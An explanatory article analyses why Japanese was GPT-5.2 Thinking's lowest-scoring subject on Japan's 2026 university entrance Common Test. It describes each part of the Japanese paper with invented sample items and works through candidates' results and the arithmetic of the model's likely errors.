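# Japanese as GPT-5.2 Thinking's weakest subject on Japan's 2026 university entrance exam

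## What was the test, and how did GPT-5.2 Thinking score in Japanese?

In January 2026, the Tokyo company LifePrompt and the business newspaper Nikkei tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, an AI model from OpenAI, on 15 subjects of Japan's national university entrance exam. The model lost about 20 of the 200 points in Japanese, and its score of 90 percent was its lowest in any subject. It scored 96.9 percent overall, with full marks in nine subjects.

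The model's 90 percent in Japanese was low only compared with its other scores. Nikkei put the human candidates' average over the same subjects at an estimated 58.1, a figure reported in English by the Chinese news agency Xinhua and Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*. An applicant to the University of Tokyo's very competitive Human Sciences I programme needed about 89 percent overall this year for an even chance of admission, according to Kawaijuku, one of Japan's large cram schools. The Kyodo news agency included that figure in its report of LifePrompt's announcement, which Japan Today ran as *ChatGPT gets full marks in 9 Japan unified university entrance exam subjects*. The model's score in its worst subject was therefore roughly the same as the overall score a strong applicant to that programme needs.

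### The exam

The exam is the Common Test, which is multiple-choice and takes place each January. In 2026, the main sitting was on 17 and 18 January. Roughly 500,000 people applied, and 813 universities, colleges and junior colleges use the results to screen applicants. Candidates choose from 21 subjects in seven areas, depending on where they are applying. No candidate takes all 15 subjects that LifePrompt and Nikkei chose, so the model's overall score can't be compared exactly with any candidate's.

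The Japanese exam (*kokugo*, "national language") tests reading comprehension and is meant for people who have mostly grown up with the language. Its passages are in modern Japanese, classical Japanese and kanbun, which makes it roughly like a demanding English comprehension exam with some Chaucer and Latin. A model can write faultless Japanese and still get a question wrong.

The exam is convenient for testing AI because it is multiple choice. Each question has one official answer, so the score does not depend on a marker's judgment. However, the answers give very little information about how a model read the passage. A model can find the right answer by eliminating weak options without understanding the passage, and a wrong answer does not by itself show where the model misread it.

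### The score beside the other subjects

The South Korean newspapers Segye Ilbo and Dong-A Ilbo both summarised Nikkei's article of 20 January. Segye Ilbo reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 91 percent in geography, 96.5 in English and 97 in Japanese history, with full marks in both mathematics papers and in chemistry. Kyodo also reported perfect scores in informatics and in politics and economy, and Dong-A Ilbo added basic physics. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the same test and each scored about 91 percent overall.

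Segye Ilbo rounded the model's overall result of 96.9 percent to 97 and called it an average, but the figure is probably the total points won divided by the total points available. Nine subjects stood at 100 percent and four others at 90, 91, 96.5 and 97. For the plain mean of all 15 percentages to be 96.9, the remaining two would have to average about 89.5, which would put at least one of them below 90, supposedly the lowest score. Rounding leaves a little room for that mean, but Toyo Keizai's *正答率97％！ 最新｢GPT-5.2｣が大学入学共通テストでたたき出した"驚愕の数字"が示唆する《AI脅威論》では済まされない現実*, an article on the business magazine's website, also uses the Japanese word for a score rate. If so, a 200-point subject such as Japanese counts twice as much as a 100-point subject such as geography, and the 20 points lost in Japanese make up a good part of all the points the model lost.

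### LifePrompt and its earlier tests

LifePrompt is a small AI company whose business includes advising firms on how to adopt AI (ReseMom, 2025), so it has some commercial interest in comparing models. After the January results, its head, Satoshi Endo, recommended that businesses use OpenAI's models for finance and legal work, where precision counts, and Google's or Anthropic's for quick jobs such as summarising documents. This commercial interest is a reason to read the ranking of the three makers with a little caution, but it is hard to see how it would bias a maker's score in Japanese relative to its score in chemistry.

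In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics began an earlier project to get an AI system through university entrance exams, with the aim of reaching the standard for the University of Tokyo. According to Toyo Keizai, the institute gave up on that goal in 2016, after its system had reached an overall deviation score of about 57. The average on that scale is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so the system was somewhat better than the average candidate but well short of the level needed for the University of Tokyo.

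LifePrompt began its own series with the January 2024 exam, which fell in the 2023 school year, the start date Toyo Keizai gives. OpenAI's model scored 66 percent that year, against 51 for Anthropic's and 43 for Google's. In 2025, OpenAI's score rose to about 91 percent, a gain of 24.4 percentage points according to ReseMom.

News reports disagree on what the 66 and the 91 measure. Dong-A Ilbo and Segye Ilbo both treated them as overall results, while Kyodo reported them for a narrower set of subjects, those that applicants to Human Sciences I typically choose. The 2026 result rounds to 97 percent on either basis, so scores clearly rose, but the size of each year's increase may apply only to those subjects.

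There is no such series for Japanese. ReseMom's notice of the 2025 test gives the total but no separate score for Japanese, and the 2026 reports that cover 2024 and 2025 also give only totals for those years. Japanese may have been the model's worst subject from the start, or it may have been a middling one that mathematics and the sciences have since overtaken. These two possibilities would suggest different explanations of the 90 percent.

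### The model

GPT-5.2 Thinking is a reasoning model, which means it produces intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, along with a faster version called Instant and a more expensive one called Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presented it mainly as a tool for professional work with spreadsheets, code, charts and long documents.

Some of the January results are about what that announcement would suggest. OpenAI reported 100 percent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 92.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the model ought to do very well in school mathematics and chemistry. The announcement is much less useful for predicting the Japanese score. Its one broad multilingual figure comes from MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge translated into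 a range of languages, where GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 89.6 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 89.5. OpenAI gave no figure for Japanese alone, and MMMLU tests knowledge more than the ability to read a story.

GPT-5.2 Thinking is no longer OpenAI's best model, and its 90 percent score reflects the state of the art at the start of 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its top model for professional work, and the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Sol, as reported in ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6.2」の「Astra」と「Sol」を公開 AI自己改善能力は初の「High」に* (2026).

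### The conditions

LifePrompt blocked access to search engines, so the model had to rely on the exam paper and its training, and could not look up the answer keys that appear online soon after each sitting. OpenAI had released the model more than five weeks before the exam, and LifePrompt announced the results on Tuesday 20 January, two days after the last paper, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the questions in training. It may still have known some of the works from which the examiners took their passages, which would help somewhat with questions about them.

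The models worked within the exam's time limits, according to Segye Ilbo. Dong-A Ilbo reported that Gemini and Claude took as little as four minutes per subject from the entry of the questions to the finished answers, and about 20 minutes for slow subjects such as mathematics and Japanese. GPT-5.2 Thinking took two to three times as long. If that ratio held for Japanese, it spent about 40 to 60 minutes on the paper, for which human candidates get 90 minutes. Neither newspaper gave its actual time for Japanese, but a lack of time seems unlikely to explain the lost points.

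Much else about the set-up is missing. Neither Kyodo nor the newspapers that summarised Nikkei reported any of the following:

- whether LifePrompt entered the Japanese paper as typed text or as images of the pages
- the wording of the prompt
- the reasoning effort, and whether the model had tools other than search
- the number of runs
- who marked the answers

The last of these matters least, because marking a multiple-choice paper only means checking it against a key. The form of the input could matter a good deal, since a model may misread a character on a scanned page before it begins to interpret the text. The models' errors in geography are indirect evidence that they received images in at least that subject. They struggled with maps that distinguish Japan's 47 prefectures by colour, and with questions that combine maps with graphs. This doesn't show how they received the Japanese paper,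 which is mostly text and could have been typed or pasted in.

LifePrompt gave more detail about a later test. In April 2026 it published the same model's results on the University of Tokyo's and Kyoto University's own entrance exams, which ask for written answers. The company converted the PDFs of the papers into images, again without web search, and instructors from Kawaijuku marked the written answers by the standards they apply to real candidates (황, 2026, *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아*). The company may have handled the January papers in the same way, but this is a guess.

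It is also unclear from the January reports how much reasoning the model was set to do and whether it had tools. OpenAI let developers choose the reasoning level and added a new top level, called xhigh, with this release. The company ran nearly all of its own benchmarks at the highest level available and cautioned that ChatGPT might give slightly different output. On questions about charts from scientific papers, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 88.7 percent with Python and 82.1 percent without it, and OpenAI recommended turning on the Python tool for visual tasks of this kind. A tester who used a middling reasoning level and no tools would have measured less than the model's best performance.

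The score could also vary between runs, because a model can answer the same item differently on a second attempt. One item on the Japanese paper can be worth several points, so a couple of changed answers would shift the score noticeably. Testers' results in mathematics seem to have differed. LifePrompt recorded full marks on both mathematics papers, but in Toyo Keizai's *AIも間違えた2026共通テストの問題。生成AIが得意の数学で満点を取れなかった理由を東大院生が解説*, a University of Tokyo graduate student sets out to explain why ChatGPT-5.2 missed full marks on the 2026 mathematics questions. The two trials may have used different versions of the model or different prompts, or the difference may be due to chance. A score from one tester is therefore better read as a sample than as a fixed property of the model.

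Endo told Kyodo that the model had earned full marks in mathematics through better processing and reading, but that in the Japanese test "it still cannot adequately organize information written in Japanese." This explanation seems slightly at odds with OpenAI's announcement, which reported large gains in connecting information scattered through documents far longer than any exam passage. Both could be right if organising information is harder for the model in Japanese than in English, or if the exam rewards something else. Kyodo's report gives no example of an item the model got wrong, so the explanation remains the impression of someone who saw the answers.

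## What does the Japanese paper ask?

The Japanese paper has five parts, each with one or more texts and questions about them. The first three parts are in modern Japanese, the fourth is in classical Japanese, and the fifth is in kanbun, Chinese text with small marks that show Japanese readers the word order and the endings to add. In 2026, 94.5 percent of people who sat any part of the Common Test took Japanese, and only English had a larger share, according to *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), a review of the results by 旺文社 教育情報センター, the publisher Obunsha's education research centre.

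The official outline of the 2026 subjects, *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト出題教科・科目の出題方法等* (2025), limits the exam to two courses, "Modern Japanese" and "Language and Culture". Both are compulsory in Japanese high schools, so the paper tests reading for the whole age group. The present layout dates from 2025, when the examiners added a fifth part and lengthened the exam from 80 minutes to 90. The three modern parts carry 110 points in total. In 2025, the essay and the story were worth 45 points each and the practical text 20. Classical Japanese and kanbun also carry 45 points each, so nearly half of the marks depend on forms of language that nobody now grows up speaking.

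At the end of 2019, just over a year before the first Common Test, the government shelved a plan for written answers in Japanese and mathematics (木村, 2024, *新学習指導要領下の大学入学共通テスト*). Candidates therefore never have to put the meaning of a passage into their own words. Instead, they choose from several statements of its meaning, written by the examiners, and decide which one the wording supports. The keyed answer, the option that the examiners count as correct, usually paraphrases the passage. The distractors, which are wrong options written to look plausible, often borrow the passage's vocabulary, so a candidate who only looks for matching words will tend to choose one of them.

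### The essay: art as a gift

The first part is an argumentative essay by Asumi Sakurai on art as a gift, from a scholarly book on art education edited by Kayoko Komatsu. As in 2025, the examiners used a single source, a layout close to that of the Center Test, which the Common Test replaced in 2021. Kyoto University's student newspaper, 京都大学新聞, reviews some of the works behind the exam's passages each year, and its *解かずに読む 共テ書評2026* (2026) gives a fairly full account of Sakurai's argument.

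Sakurai writes about arts-based research, the idea that making a work of art can be a kind of inquiry. The argument starts from the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who held that a gift carries something of the giver's story, a surplus that nobody can trade for anything else. It also starts from the French thinker Georges Bataille, who held that destroying the logic of usefulness exposes a region of "non-knowledge", which is also beyond exchange. Sakurai groups art with the gift, and groups money, language and scientific reasoning with exchange because people trust them to put things into words and measure their value.

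After discussing theory, the essay describes one of Sakurai's own projects. Artists from different backgrounds talked about their different approaches to making a work, and Sakurai mapped these conversations and showed the map to viewers. Reviewing the conversations to draw the map exposed misunderstandings, which led to new conversations and interpretations. Sakurai concludes that artists can share something that resists understanding by giving it a physical form, without explaining it away. On this view, any art-making that involves such reflection counts as research.

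One sentence of the essay, which 京都大学新聞 prints above its review, shows why this sort of prose is hard. It uses the word *mono*, "thing", three times in quotation marks. The first *mono* is something abstract that nobody can exchange, such as a person's way of thinking, while the second and third are physical objects. The word for exchange, *kōkan*, also changes meaning between its two uses, so Sakurai's claim that what cannot be exchanged becomes open to exchange only seems contradictory. The first *kōkan* means swapping a thing for its equivalent in words or money. The second is part of a phrase built on an idiom about the chopping board, which means putting a matter up for discussion.

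If the examiners asked what this sentence means, a correct option might be that a material form lets other people engage with an experience while its ambiguity remains. A good distractor would be that a material form makes clear to other people what words had failed to explain. This reverses Sakurai's point that the ambiguity survives, but it shares most of its content with the correct option and sounds like common sense about art. To choose between them, a candidate has to keep track of what each noun refers to and notice that one short phrase about ambiguity determines which option is correct.

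Some items in an essay part need less interpretation than this. In recent years, the examiners have opened the first part with kanji items, which test vocabulary and spelling. Candidates see a word spelled out in phonetic script and choose another word that uses the same character. The items that follow are generally about an underlined phrase, the reason for a claim or the organisation of the passage, and candidates need to understand the whole argument to answer them.

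### The story: a mother who gave up the violin

The second part used an extract from "Kage ni taishite" (roughly, "Facing the Shadow"), a short story by Shusaku Endo, the novelist best known abroad for *Silence*. The examiners added a student's notes on the story and a dialogue about it, so candidates had to read the story and also follow other people's attempts to interpret it.

The literary scholar 笛木 explains in *遠藤周作「影に対して」論* that the manuscript of the story turned up among papers deposited at the Endo museum in Nagasaki. Endo's address on the manuscript paper suggests that he wrote it no earlier than March 1963. News of the manuscript came out in June 2020, a literary magazine printed the full text that summer, and the publisher Shinchosha included it in a book in October. The story had been in print for more than five years when GPT-5.2 Thinking took the exam, so it is one of the works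 that the model may have known from training.

Suguro, the main character, has given up on becoming a novelist and works as a translator to support his wife and child. His parents divorced when he was young. His mother was so absorbed in her violin practice that she took no notice when he spoke to her, while his father wanted an ordinary life. The story moves between Suguro's boyhood and his present, and the two households begin to resemble each other. The examiners chose a scene from his boyhood in which his mother has stopped playing and does housework like an "ordinary housewife".

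According to the reviewer in 京都大学新聞, the boy, Suguro, is glad to have won his mother from the violin and to have her to himself, but part of him senses her loneliness at being robbed of her music. The reviewer says he understands that she will not be only his "mother", yet can't bring himself to accept it.

These two sentences are enough to show how a fiction item works. The invented item below uses the reviewer's description as its passage, and its question is how the boy feels now that his mother has taken up housework.

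1. He enjoys having her attention, but has a vague sense that she is lonely without her music.
2. He is so tormented by the loss of her music that he can take no pleasure in her company.
3. He enjoys having her attention, but is uneasy because his father may find fault with her housework.
4. He enjoys having her attention, and is moved that she has started to teach him the violin.
5. He looks down on her for settling for the ordinary life that his father wanted.

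The answer key gives option 1, and specific words support each half of it. The reviewer's verb *yorokobu*, "is glad", supports the boy's enjoyment, and *dokoka de kanjitotte iru*, "somewhere senses", supports the vague awareness. The verb *ubawareta* means that someone or something took the mother's music from her, which explains why she would be lonely and not simply tired.

Option 2 has the right cause but exaggerates the feeling. "Somewhere senses" describes the boy's faint awareness, which doesn't fit with torment. The option also rules out the gladness that the reviewer mentions first. A candidate who understood that the scene is sad could still choose it, because it is the saddest option.

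Option 3 describes the boy's mood almost perfectly and gives the wrong reason for it. His father does want an ordinary household, so the detail sounds plausible. But the boy is uneasy because of what his mother has lost, and nothing in the two sentences connects his unease with his father's opinion of her housework. Examiners like this type of distractor because the first half is true, and a hurried reader may stop checking there.

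The violin lessons in option 4 do not appear in the story. They would be plausible in a story about a mother, a son and a violin, so a reader who fills gaps from general experience may assume them without noticing. The only safe check is to look in the text for words that report the lessons.

Option 5 is the most interesting distractor because it describes an attitude Suguro shows elsewhere in the story, but not towards his mother in this scene. He does despise an ordinary life, and he mocks his father as a philistine and resents him for the divorce. Here, though, his mother's ordinary life is exactly what pleases him. Someone who knew the whole story could be more tempted by this option than someone who had read only the extract.

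Knowing the whole story could also mislead a reader about the extract's theme. The reviewer thinks the extract is the clearest picture of a parent as a separate person, with a life the child can't share, but doubts that this is the story's main theme. The larger theme is the parent as a part of oneself. The adult Suguro recognises his father's gestures and timidity in his own behaviour, and his mother's demand that he avoid the safe road still troubles him. An answer about inherited weakness might do well in an essay on the story but be wrong for an exam question on this scene. If the model knew the story from its training data, that could have helped it with the setting and names but led it to the wrong theme.

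The invented item is easier than a real one in one important respect, because the reviewer has already named the boy's feelings. A novelist usually only implies them through a gesture, a remark or a pause. In the exam, the candidate has to infer the feeling from the scene and then compare it with the options. Two good readers might describe the feeling in slightly different words, so the candidate also has to judge which differences matter.

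Examiners also ask what effect a description or a change of viewpoint has on the reader. Endo's story has plenty of material for such questions. The subtitle of 笛木's article links the passing of the seasons with changes in the "shadow" of the title, and a reader who took the weather as mere background would miss that link. To answer such questions, candidates have to connect a detail of the writing with a feeling the writer never names.

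The questions also use notes and a dialogue between students. When the dialogue has a gap, the right option has to agree with the story and continue the speaker's line of thought, so an option that is true of the story can still be wrong if it answers a different point. Most adults follow a line of thought in conversation without thinking about it, but exam candidates have to do it while keeping three texts in mind and remembering who holds which view.

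### The practical text: a draft about sardines

The examiners introduced the third part in 2025 to cover practical writing. In 2026 it consisted of a student's text and the material the student had used, including one diagram. The subject was the picture book *Iwashi* ("Sardines"). The examiners quoted an interview with its editor, Masaya Yamagata, who said that because the book was for children of five or six, its makers had cut every message except that sardines live in shoals.

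In the book, a huge shoal of fish fills the page, and then larger and larger hunters attack it, according to the review in 京都大学新聞. A tern dives in, yellowtail and whales follow, and finally a fishing boat's net closes around the shoal. About 40 bedraggled fish survive, by the reviewer's count. They join other survivors to form a new shoal, and the young that hatch from their eggs form shoals in turn.

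The candidate works on a text of this kind more like an editor than a literary critic, usually by checking whether a statement in the draft agrees with the source, choosing a sentence that would strengthen the draft, or deciding where a piece of evidence belongs. Suppose the draft claimed that the book teaches children about the sardine's main predators. Predators fill several pages, which seems to support the claim, but Yamagata explains that the makers cut everything that did not serve the message about shoals. The candidate would have to see that the attacks are there to show why a shoal matters.

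This part is fairly easy to read, with no archaic verbs to parse or unspoken grief to infer. The difficulty is in separating the student's opinion, the editor's intention and the contents of the book, because an option can easily attribute one person's view to another. This part had a graph in 2025 but not in 2026, so candidates who had practised reading graphs did not need that skill here.

### Classical Japanese: endings, honorifics and missing subjects

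The fourth part is in the literary language of premodern Japan. In 2025, the examiners combined two works with a dialogue between students. In 2026, they used only two passages from one work, so candidates had just one author's style and one set of characters to get used to.

A modern Japanese reader recognises many of the words in a classical passage but can still misunderstand it badly, partly because of the verb endings. For example, *hana sakinu* means that the flowers have bloomed, while *hana sakanu* describes flowers that do not bloom. The ending *-nu* marks a completed action in the first phrase and is a form of the negative in the second. Only the vowel before it distinguishes the two.

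Classical writers also leave out the subject, often for several sentences in a row. Honorifics help the reader work out who it is. The auxiliary verb *tamau* shows respect for the person who performs an action, while humble verbs such as *tatematsuru*, "to offer", show respect for the person who receives it. Suppose an unnamed person sends a letter in a scene that includes a page boy. If the writer uses both forms, the sender and recipient are both people of standing, so the boy is neither. If the writer uses only the humble verb, the boy may well be the sender. Candidates learn to use these forms to identify people by social rank, roughly as readers of English use "he" and "she" to identify them by gender.

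The opening sentence of *The Tale of Genji*, written in the early eleventh century, contains most of these difficulties. It is probably too famous to use in a real exam, but it makes a convenient short example. The narrator has just mentioned the many consorts who served at court in a certain emperor's reign. The sentence then continues: *ito yamugotonaki kiwa ni wa aranu ga, sugurete tokimeki-tamau arikeri*. An examiner could underline these words, ask what they mean, and offer the following options:

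1. One woman, though not of the very highest rank, enjoyed exceptional favour.
2. One woman, who was of the very highest rank, enjoyed exceptional favour.
3. One woman, who was of humble birth, enjoyed exceptional favour.
4. One woman, though not of the very highest rank, felt her heart beat with excitement.
5. The emperor, though not of the very highest rank, enjoyed exceptional success.

Option 1 is correct. Option 2 misreads the *-nu* of *aranu* as marking a completed action, but the vowel before it shows that it is negative. Option 3 says the woman is of humble birth, which is the same kind of overstatement found in the fiction item. With a negative, *ito* means "not so very", so her rank is somewhat below the top. Option 4 relies on the modern meaning of *tokimeku*, which describes a fluttering heart. In the older language, it means to prosper or to be in favour.

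Option 5 has the wrong subject, and it is the hardest to rule out from grammar alone. The clause has no noun for the person, and the honorific *tamau* would suit an emperor at least as well as a consort. To identify the subject, a reader has to remember the many consorts mentioned earlier and see that the narrator is now picking out one of them.

This sort of reading depends heavily on knowledge. A candidate who has learned the endings and the older meanings can eliminate three of the four distractors almost mechanically. The rest is more like reading the modern story, because the candidate still has to follow who is doing what, and often why. Court literature especially leaves many feelings unspoken, so a candidate can get every verb right and still misjudge the scene.

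### Kanbun: Chinese read as Japanese

The fifth part, on classical Chinese, depends even more on rules. Educated Japanese people read and wrote classical Chinese for more than a thousand years and developed a way of turning it into Japanese as they read. The characters stay in their Chinese order on the page. Small marks beside them show which ones to read later, and small phonetic letters supply the particles and verb endings that Chinese lacks.

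The well-known Chinese proverb 百聞不如一見 shows the procedure. Its six characters mean, in order, "hundred hearings not equal one look". Japanese puts the verb at the end and the negative after the verb, so the reader takes "hundred hearings" first, skips "not" and "equal", reads "one look", then goes back for "equal" and finally "not". The result is *hyakubun wa ikken ni shikazu*, "hearing a hundred times doesn't match seeing once".

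Some characters are read twice. 未, "not yet", is read first as the adverb *imada*, "still", and again at the end of the clause as a negative ending. Another character, 豈, often introduces a rhetorical question, so "how could this be wrong?" means that it is right. A candidate who translates every character correctly but misses the rhetorical question will arrive at the opposite of the writer's meaning, and the examiners can include that opposite among the answer options.

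In past papers, the examiners have tested these skills directly. They may ask for the meaning of a single character in context, or print a phrase without its marks and offer several ways of ordering and reading it. Several of the readings can be grammatically possible when the phrase stands alone, so the candidate has to choose the one that makes sense in the story or argument.

In 2026, the examiners set one main work and one short related text, both in kanbun, whereas in 2025 they set two works. Kanbun passages are often short anecdotes with a moral, and another writer may draw a different moral from similar events. A second text therefore lets examiners ask what the two writers have in common or where they differ. Candidates must read both texts correctly before comparing them.

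### How candidates did

The 438,156 candidates who took the 2026 paper scored a mean of 116.37 out of 200 (58.2 percent), down from 126.67 (63.3 percent) in 2025. Nikkei estimated nearly the same score rate, 58.1 percent, for human candidates across the 15 subjects in its test.

旺文社 教育情報センター counts this as a large drop and names Japanese among the four subjects that lowered the overall results most. However, the mean had risen by more than 10 points in each of the two previous years, so the fall returned it to about its 2024 level. Means also tend to be high in the first year of a new curriculum, which was 2025, and people in the field had expected a decline in the second. The 2026 paper was harder than the unusually easy 2025 paper, but the drop is weaker evidence that it was hard compared with earlier years.

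The mean score in Japanese fell by about ten points out of 200, or five percentage points. Physics fell by more than 13 points out of 100, and the first mathematics paper by more than six. Japanese still mattered to candidates' totals because it carried double weight. The mean combined score for Japanese, English and two mathematics papers fell by 15.19 points, and Japanese accounted for about two thirds of that.

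The large preparatory schools agreed that the paper had become somewhat harder, according to 東洋経済オンライン's *【共通テスト2026】国語､難化の正体は…東大卒も191点* (2026), an article by a University of Tokyo graduate who runs a cram school for Japanese and scored 191 on the paper. The tutor attributes the difficulty to the third part, which dealt with an analysis of a picture book and dropped the usual graph, but found many of the other passages and items straightforward. In the tutor's view, reaching 180 points had become harder, but reaching 160 was probably easier than usual.

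The third part can't explain the whole fall, though. If it again carried 20 points, its average score would have had to drop by more than half of the available marks to lower the overall mean by 10.30 on its own. That is hard to believe, because its texts were in plain modern Japanese. Some of the loss must have come from the other four parts. The two classical parts are possible sources even though they contained fewer texts than in 2025, because candidates can lose more marks on one passage with difficult grammar than on two easy ones. The published means cover the whole paper, so they don't show which parts were responsible.

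The tutor's view that the paper helped solid candidates and hurt the best also comes from one person's experience of sitting it. When only the interim mean was available, the tutor guessed that the gap between strong and weak candidates would be small, but the final distribution was wide. The National Center for University Entrance Examinations, which runs the exam, divides candidates into nine bands. In Japanese, the top band of about 4 percent began at 171 points, and the bottom band of about 4 percent ended at 58. The middle three bands, with a little over half of all candidates, ran from 90 to 142. Without the 2025 bands, it is impossible to tell whether the gap had narrowed.

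The bands show that the tutor's two targets were demanding. A score of 160 put a candidate in roughly the top 11 percent, and 180 was well inside the top 4 percent. GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of about 180 is also in the highest band. Even the tutor, a specialist with years of practice at this kind of exam, lost nine points.

Candidates seem to have applied more cautiously after the harder exam. Kawaijuku (2026) found that applications to national and public universities held steady for the main round of entrance exams but fell by 4 percent for the later round. It suggested that lower Common Test scores had led some people not to apply, and it interpreted the drop in applications to several selective universities as a preference for safer choices. Candidates based these decisions on their total scores across all subjects, so the decisions are weak evidence about Japanese in particular. But the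 Japanese paper was worth 200 points and its mean was 10 points lower than the year before, so it must have been part of the reason for many of them.

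## What did the model get wrong, and is Japanese really its weakest subject?

GPT-5.2 Thinking lost about 20 of the 200 marks in Japanese, so between three and eight of its 37 answers were wrong. News reports of the test do not identify them. Japanese was its weakest subject only by a narrow margin. The model scored about 90 percent in Japanese and 91 percent in geography, and one different answer in either subject could have reversed the order.

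### What the press reported about the errors

The news site J-CAST, describing a TV Asahi programme, reported that the model missed questions about reading people's feelings. Satoshi Endo of LifePrompt, in a comment carried by Japan Today, instead blamed the errors on poor organisation of information written in Japanese.

Questions about feelings are mainly in the second part of the exam paper, the story about the boy and his mother. Organising information sounds more like the third part, where candidates check a student's draft against its sources, although they also need that skill for the notes and dialogue that came with the story.

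Neither account identifies a specific exam question. The account about feelings is more specific, but it passed through a television programme and then a news site, so details could easily have been lost. Nikkei's own summary, as relayed by Dong-A Ilbo, was broader. It described all three models as strong in science subjects, with mistakes that stood out in Japanese and geography.

Kyodo and the two South Korean newspapers did not print question-by-question answers, and the coverage includes no complete set of answers to the Japanese exam from any other tester. LifePrompt or Nikkei may have published their own list.

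Readers could compare such a list with the candidates' results, which are already public. In March 2026, 旺文社 教育情報センター published the correct answer, the marks and the candidates' success rate for every item, using the exam centre's data on everyone who sat the paper. With the model's 37 answers, anyone could see whether it failed on items that most candidates got wrong or on ones that most got right. Without those answers, nobody can trace the lost marks to a particular part of the paper, or tell whether the model misjudged a feeling or misread a character.

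### Which wrong answers add up to 20 marks?

The marks table implies that the model made between three and eight errors. The Japanese exam has five items worth 2 marks, two worth 3, three worth 4, seven worth 5, six worth 6, eleven worth 7 and three worth 8. The two largest items together are worth only 16 marks, fewer than the model lost, so it must have missed at least three items. It could have missed eight only if they were all five 2-mark items, both 3-mark items and one 4-mark item.

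Between those limits, 20,218 different sets of wrong answers add up to exactly 20 marks:

| Wrong answers | Example of the marks lost | Sets of items that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 + 7 + 6 | 615 |
| 4 | 7 + 6 + 5 + 2 | 6,139 |
| 5 | 7 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 2 | 9,465 |
| 6 | 6 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 3,660 |
| 7 | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 336 |
| 8 | 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 3 |

The longer sets are less likely because they require several errors among the five 2-mark items that open the essay part. On each of three of those items, more than 90 percent of candidates chose the correct answer. A model that scored 90 percent overall probably did not miss several of the five, so three to five errors in total is the most plausible range.

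The table also assumes that 90 percent means exactly 180 marks. Segye Ilbo gave the English score as 96.5, so Nikkei seems to have kept half points, which would make 180 the only total that fits. If Nikkei rounded the score from 179 or 181, the model would still have made between three and eight errors.

The total gives no clue to the part of the paper where the model went wrong, because any one of the five parts could account for the whole loss:

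| Part | Marks | Candidates' score rate | Share of all marks candidates lost | A 20-mark loss within the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 45 | 63.9% | 19% | 7 + 7 + 2 + 2 + 2 |
| Story | 45 | 69.9% | 16% | 7 + 7 + 6 |
| Practical text | 20 | 61.0% | 9% | every item wrong |
| Classical Japanese | 45 | 45.7% | 29% | 8 + 7 + 5 |
| Kanbun | 45 | 52.1% | 26% | 8 + 7 + 5 |

The TV Asahi account makes the story the most interesting case. The story has four 6-mark items and three 7-mark items. If the model lost all 20 marks there, it must have missed two 7-mark items and one 6-mark item, and only 12 of the 20,218 sets fit that pattern.

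Two of the three 7-mark items belong to the story's final question, so in this scenario the model must have missed at least one of those two. The final question is also the most likely place for the student's notes and the dialogue, though the marks table does not show what each question asked. An error there could count both as misreading a feeling and as failing to organise information from several texts, so the two press accounts may describe some of the same mistakes.

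If the model did fail mainly on the story, it struggled where the human candidates did best. More than half of them chose the correct answer on each of the story's seven items. Fewer than half did so on eight single items elsewhere in the exam, seven of them in classical Japanese and kanbun. The hardest was a kanbun item that only 17.5 percent answered correctly.

If the model had lost its 20 marks in the same pattern as the candidates, about 11 would have come from classical Japanese and kanbun and only about 3 from the story, less than the value of one story item. The TV Asahi account is therefore a fairly strong claim that the model handled the old grammar that many teenagers struggle with but missed questions about a modern story that most of them could answer. This is quite possible for a system trained on a vast amount of text, but confirming it requires the item list.

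The story may also account for only some of the lost marks. A model would also lose 20 marks if it missed a 7-mark question about the boy's feelings, an 8-mark item in classical Japanese and a 5-mark item in the practical text. A television programme could then truthfully report that the model had missed a question about feelings, and viewers might think this explained the whole score.

### Did Gemini and Claude also do badly in Japanese?

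The coverage gives no Japanese scores for Gemini 3.0 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, only Nikkei's remark that mistakes in Japanese stood out for all three models. Segye Ilbo reported that Gemini struggled in physics (81 percent) and geography (82 percent), and Claude in geography (72 percent). If these were each model's lowest results, Gemini scored more than 82 percent in Japanese and Claude more than 72, so either could have beaten GPT-5.2 Thinking's 90.

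Japanese was therefore probably not the weakest subject for the other two models. It may be the weakest only for the model that did best overall, which scored 90 percent in Japanese and higher in every other subject.

The rival models' scores would also help explain GPT-5.2 Thinking's errors. If all three models had missed the same few items, the cause would probably be the items themselves or how this generation of models reads them. Scattered errors would suggest chance or separate weaknesses in each model. Nikkei's remark makes pure chance somewhat less likely, since three companies' models had trouble in the same two subjects. However, "stood out" is vague, and even a few errors would stand out if a model got nearly everything else right.

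### Japanese and geography

The model's two lowest scores were one percentage point apart. One more correct 2-mark item in Japanese would have raised that score to 182 out of 200, tying geography at 91 percent, and any larger item would have put Japanese ahead. One more error in geography would have lowered that score to 88 at best and made geography the weakest subject.

The model lost 9 marks in geography, so it must have missed exactly three 3-mark items, because that paper has 20 items worth 3 marks and ten worth 4. It therefore answered 27 of the 30 items correctly, or 90 percent. If it also made three errors in Japanese, it answered 34 of 37 items correctly, or 91.9 percent, and geography would be the weaker subject by share of correct answers. If it made four or more errors in Japanese, Japanese would be weaker by that measure too, as it is in the published scores.

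A standard error estimates how much a score could vary by chance if the questions on a paper are treated as a sample of all the similar questions the examiners could have written. If the model has a probability *p* of answering each of *n* equally weighted questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). For *p* = 0.9 and the actual count of 37 questions, this is 4.9 percentage points.

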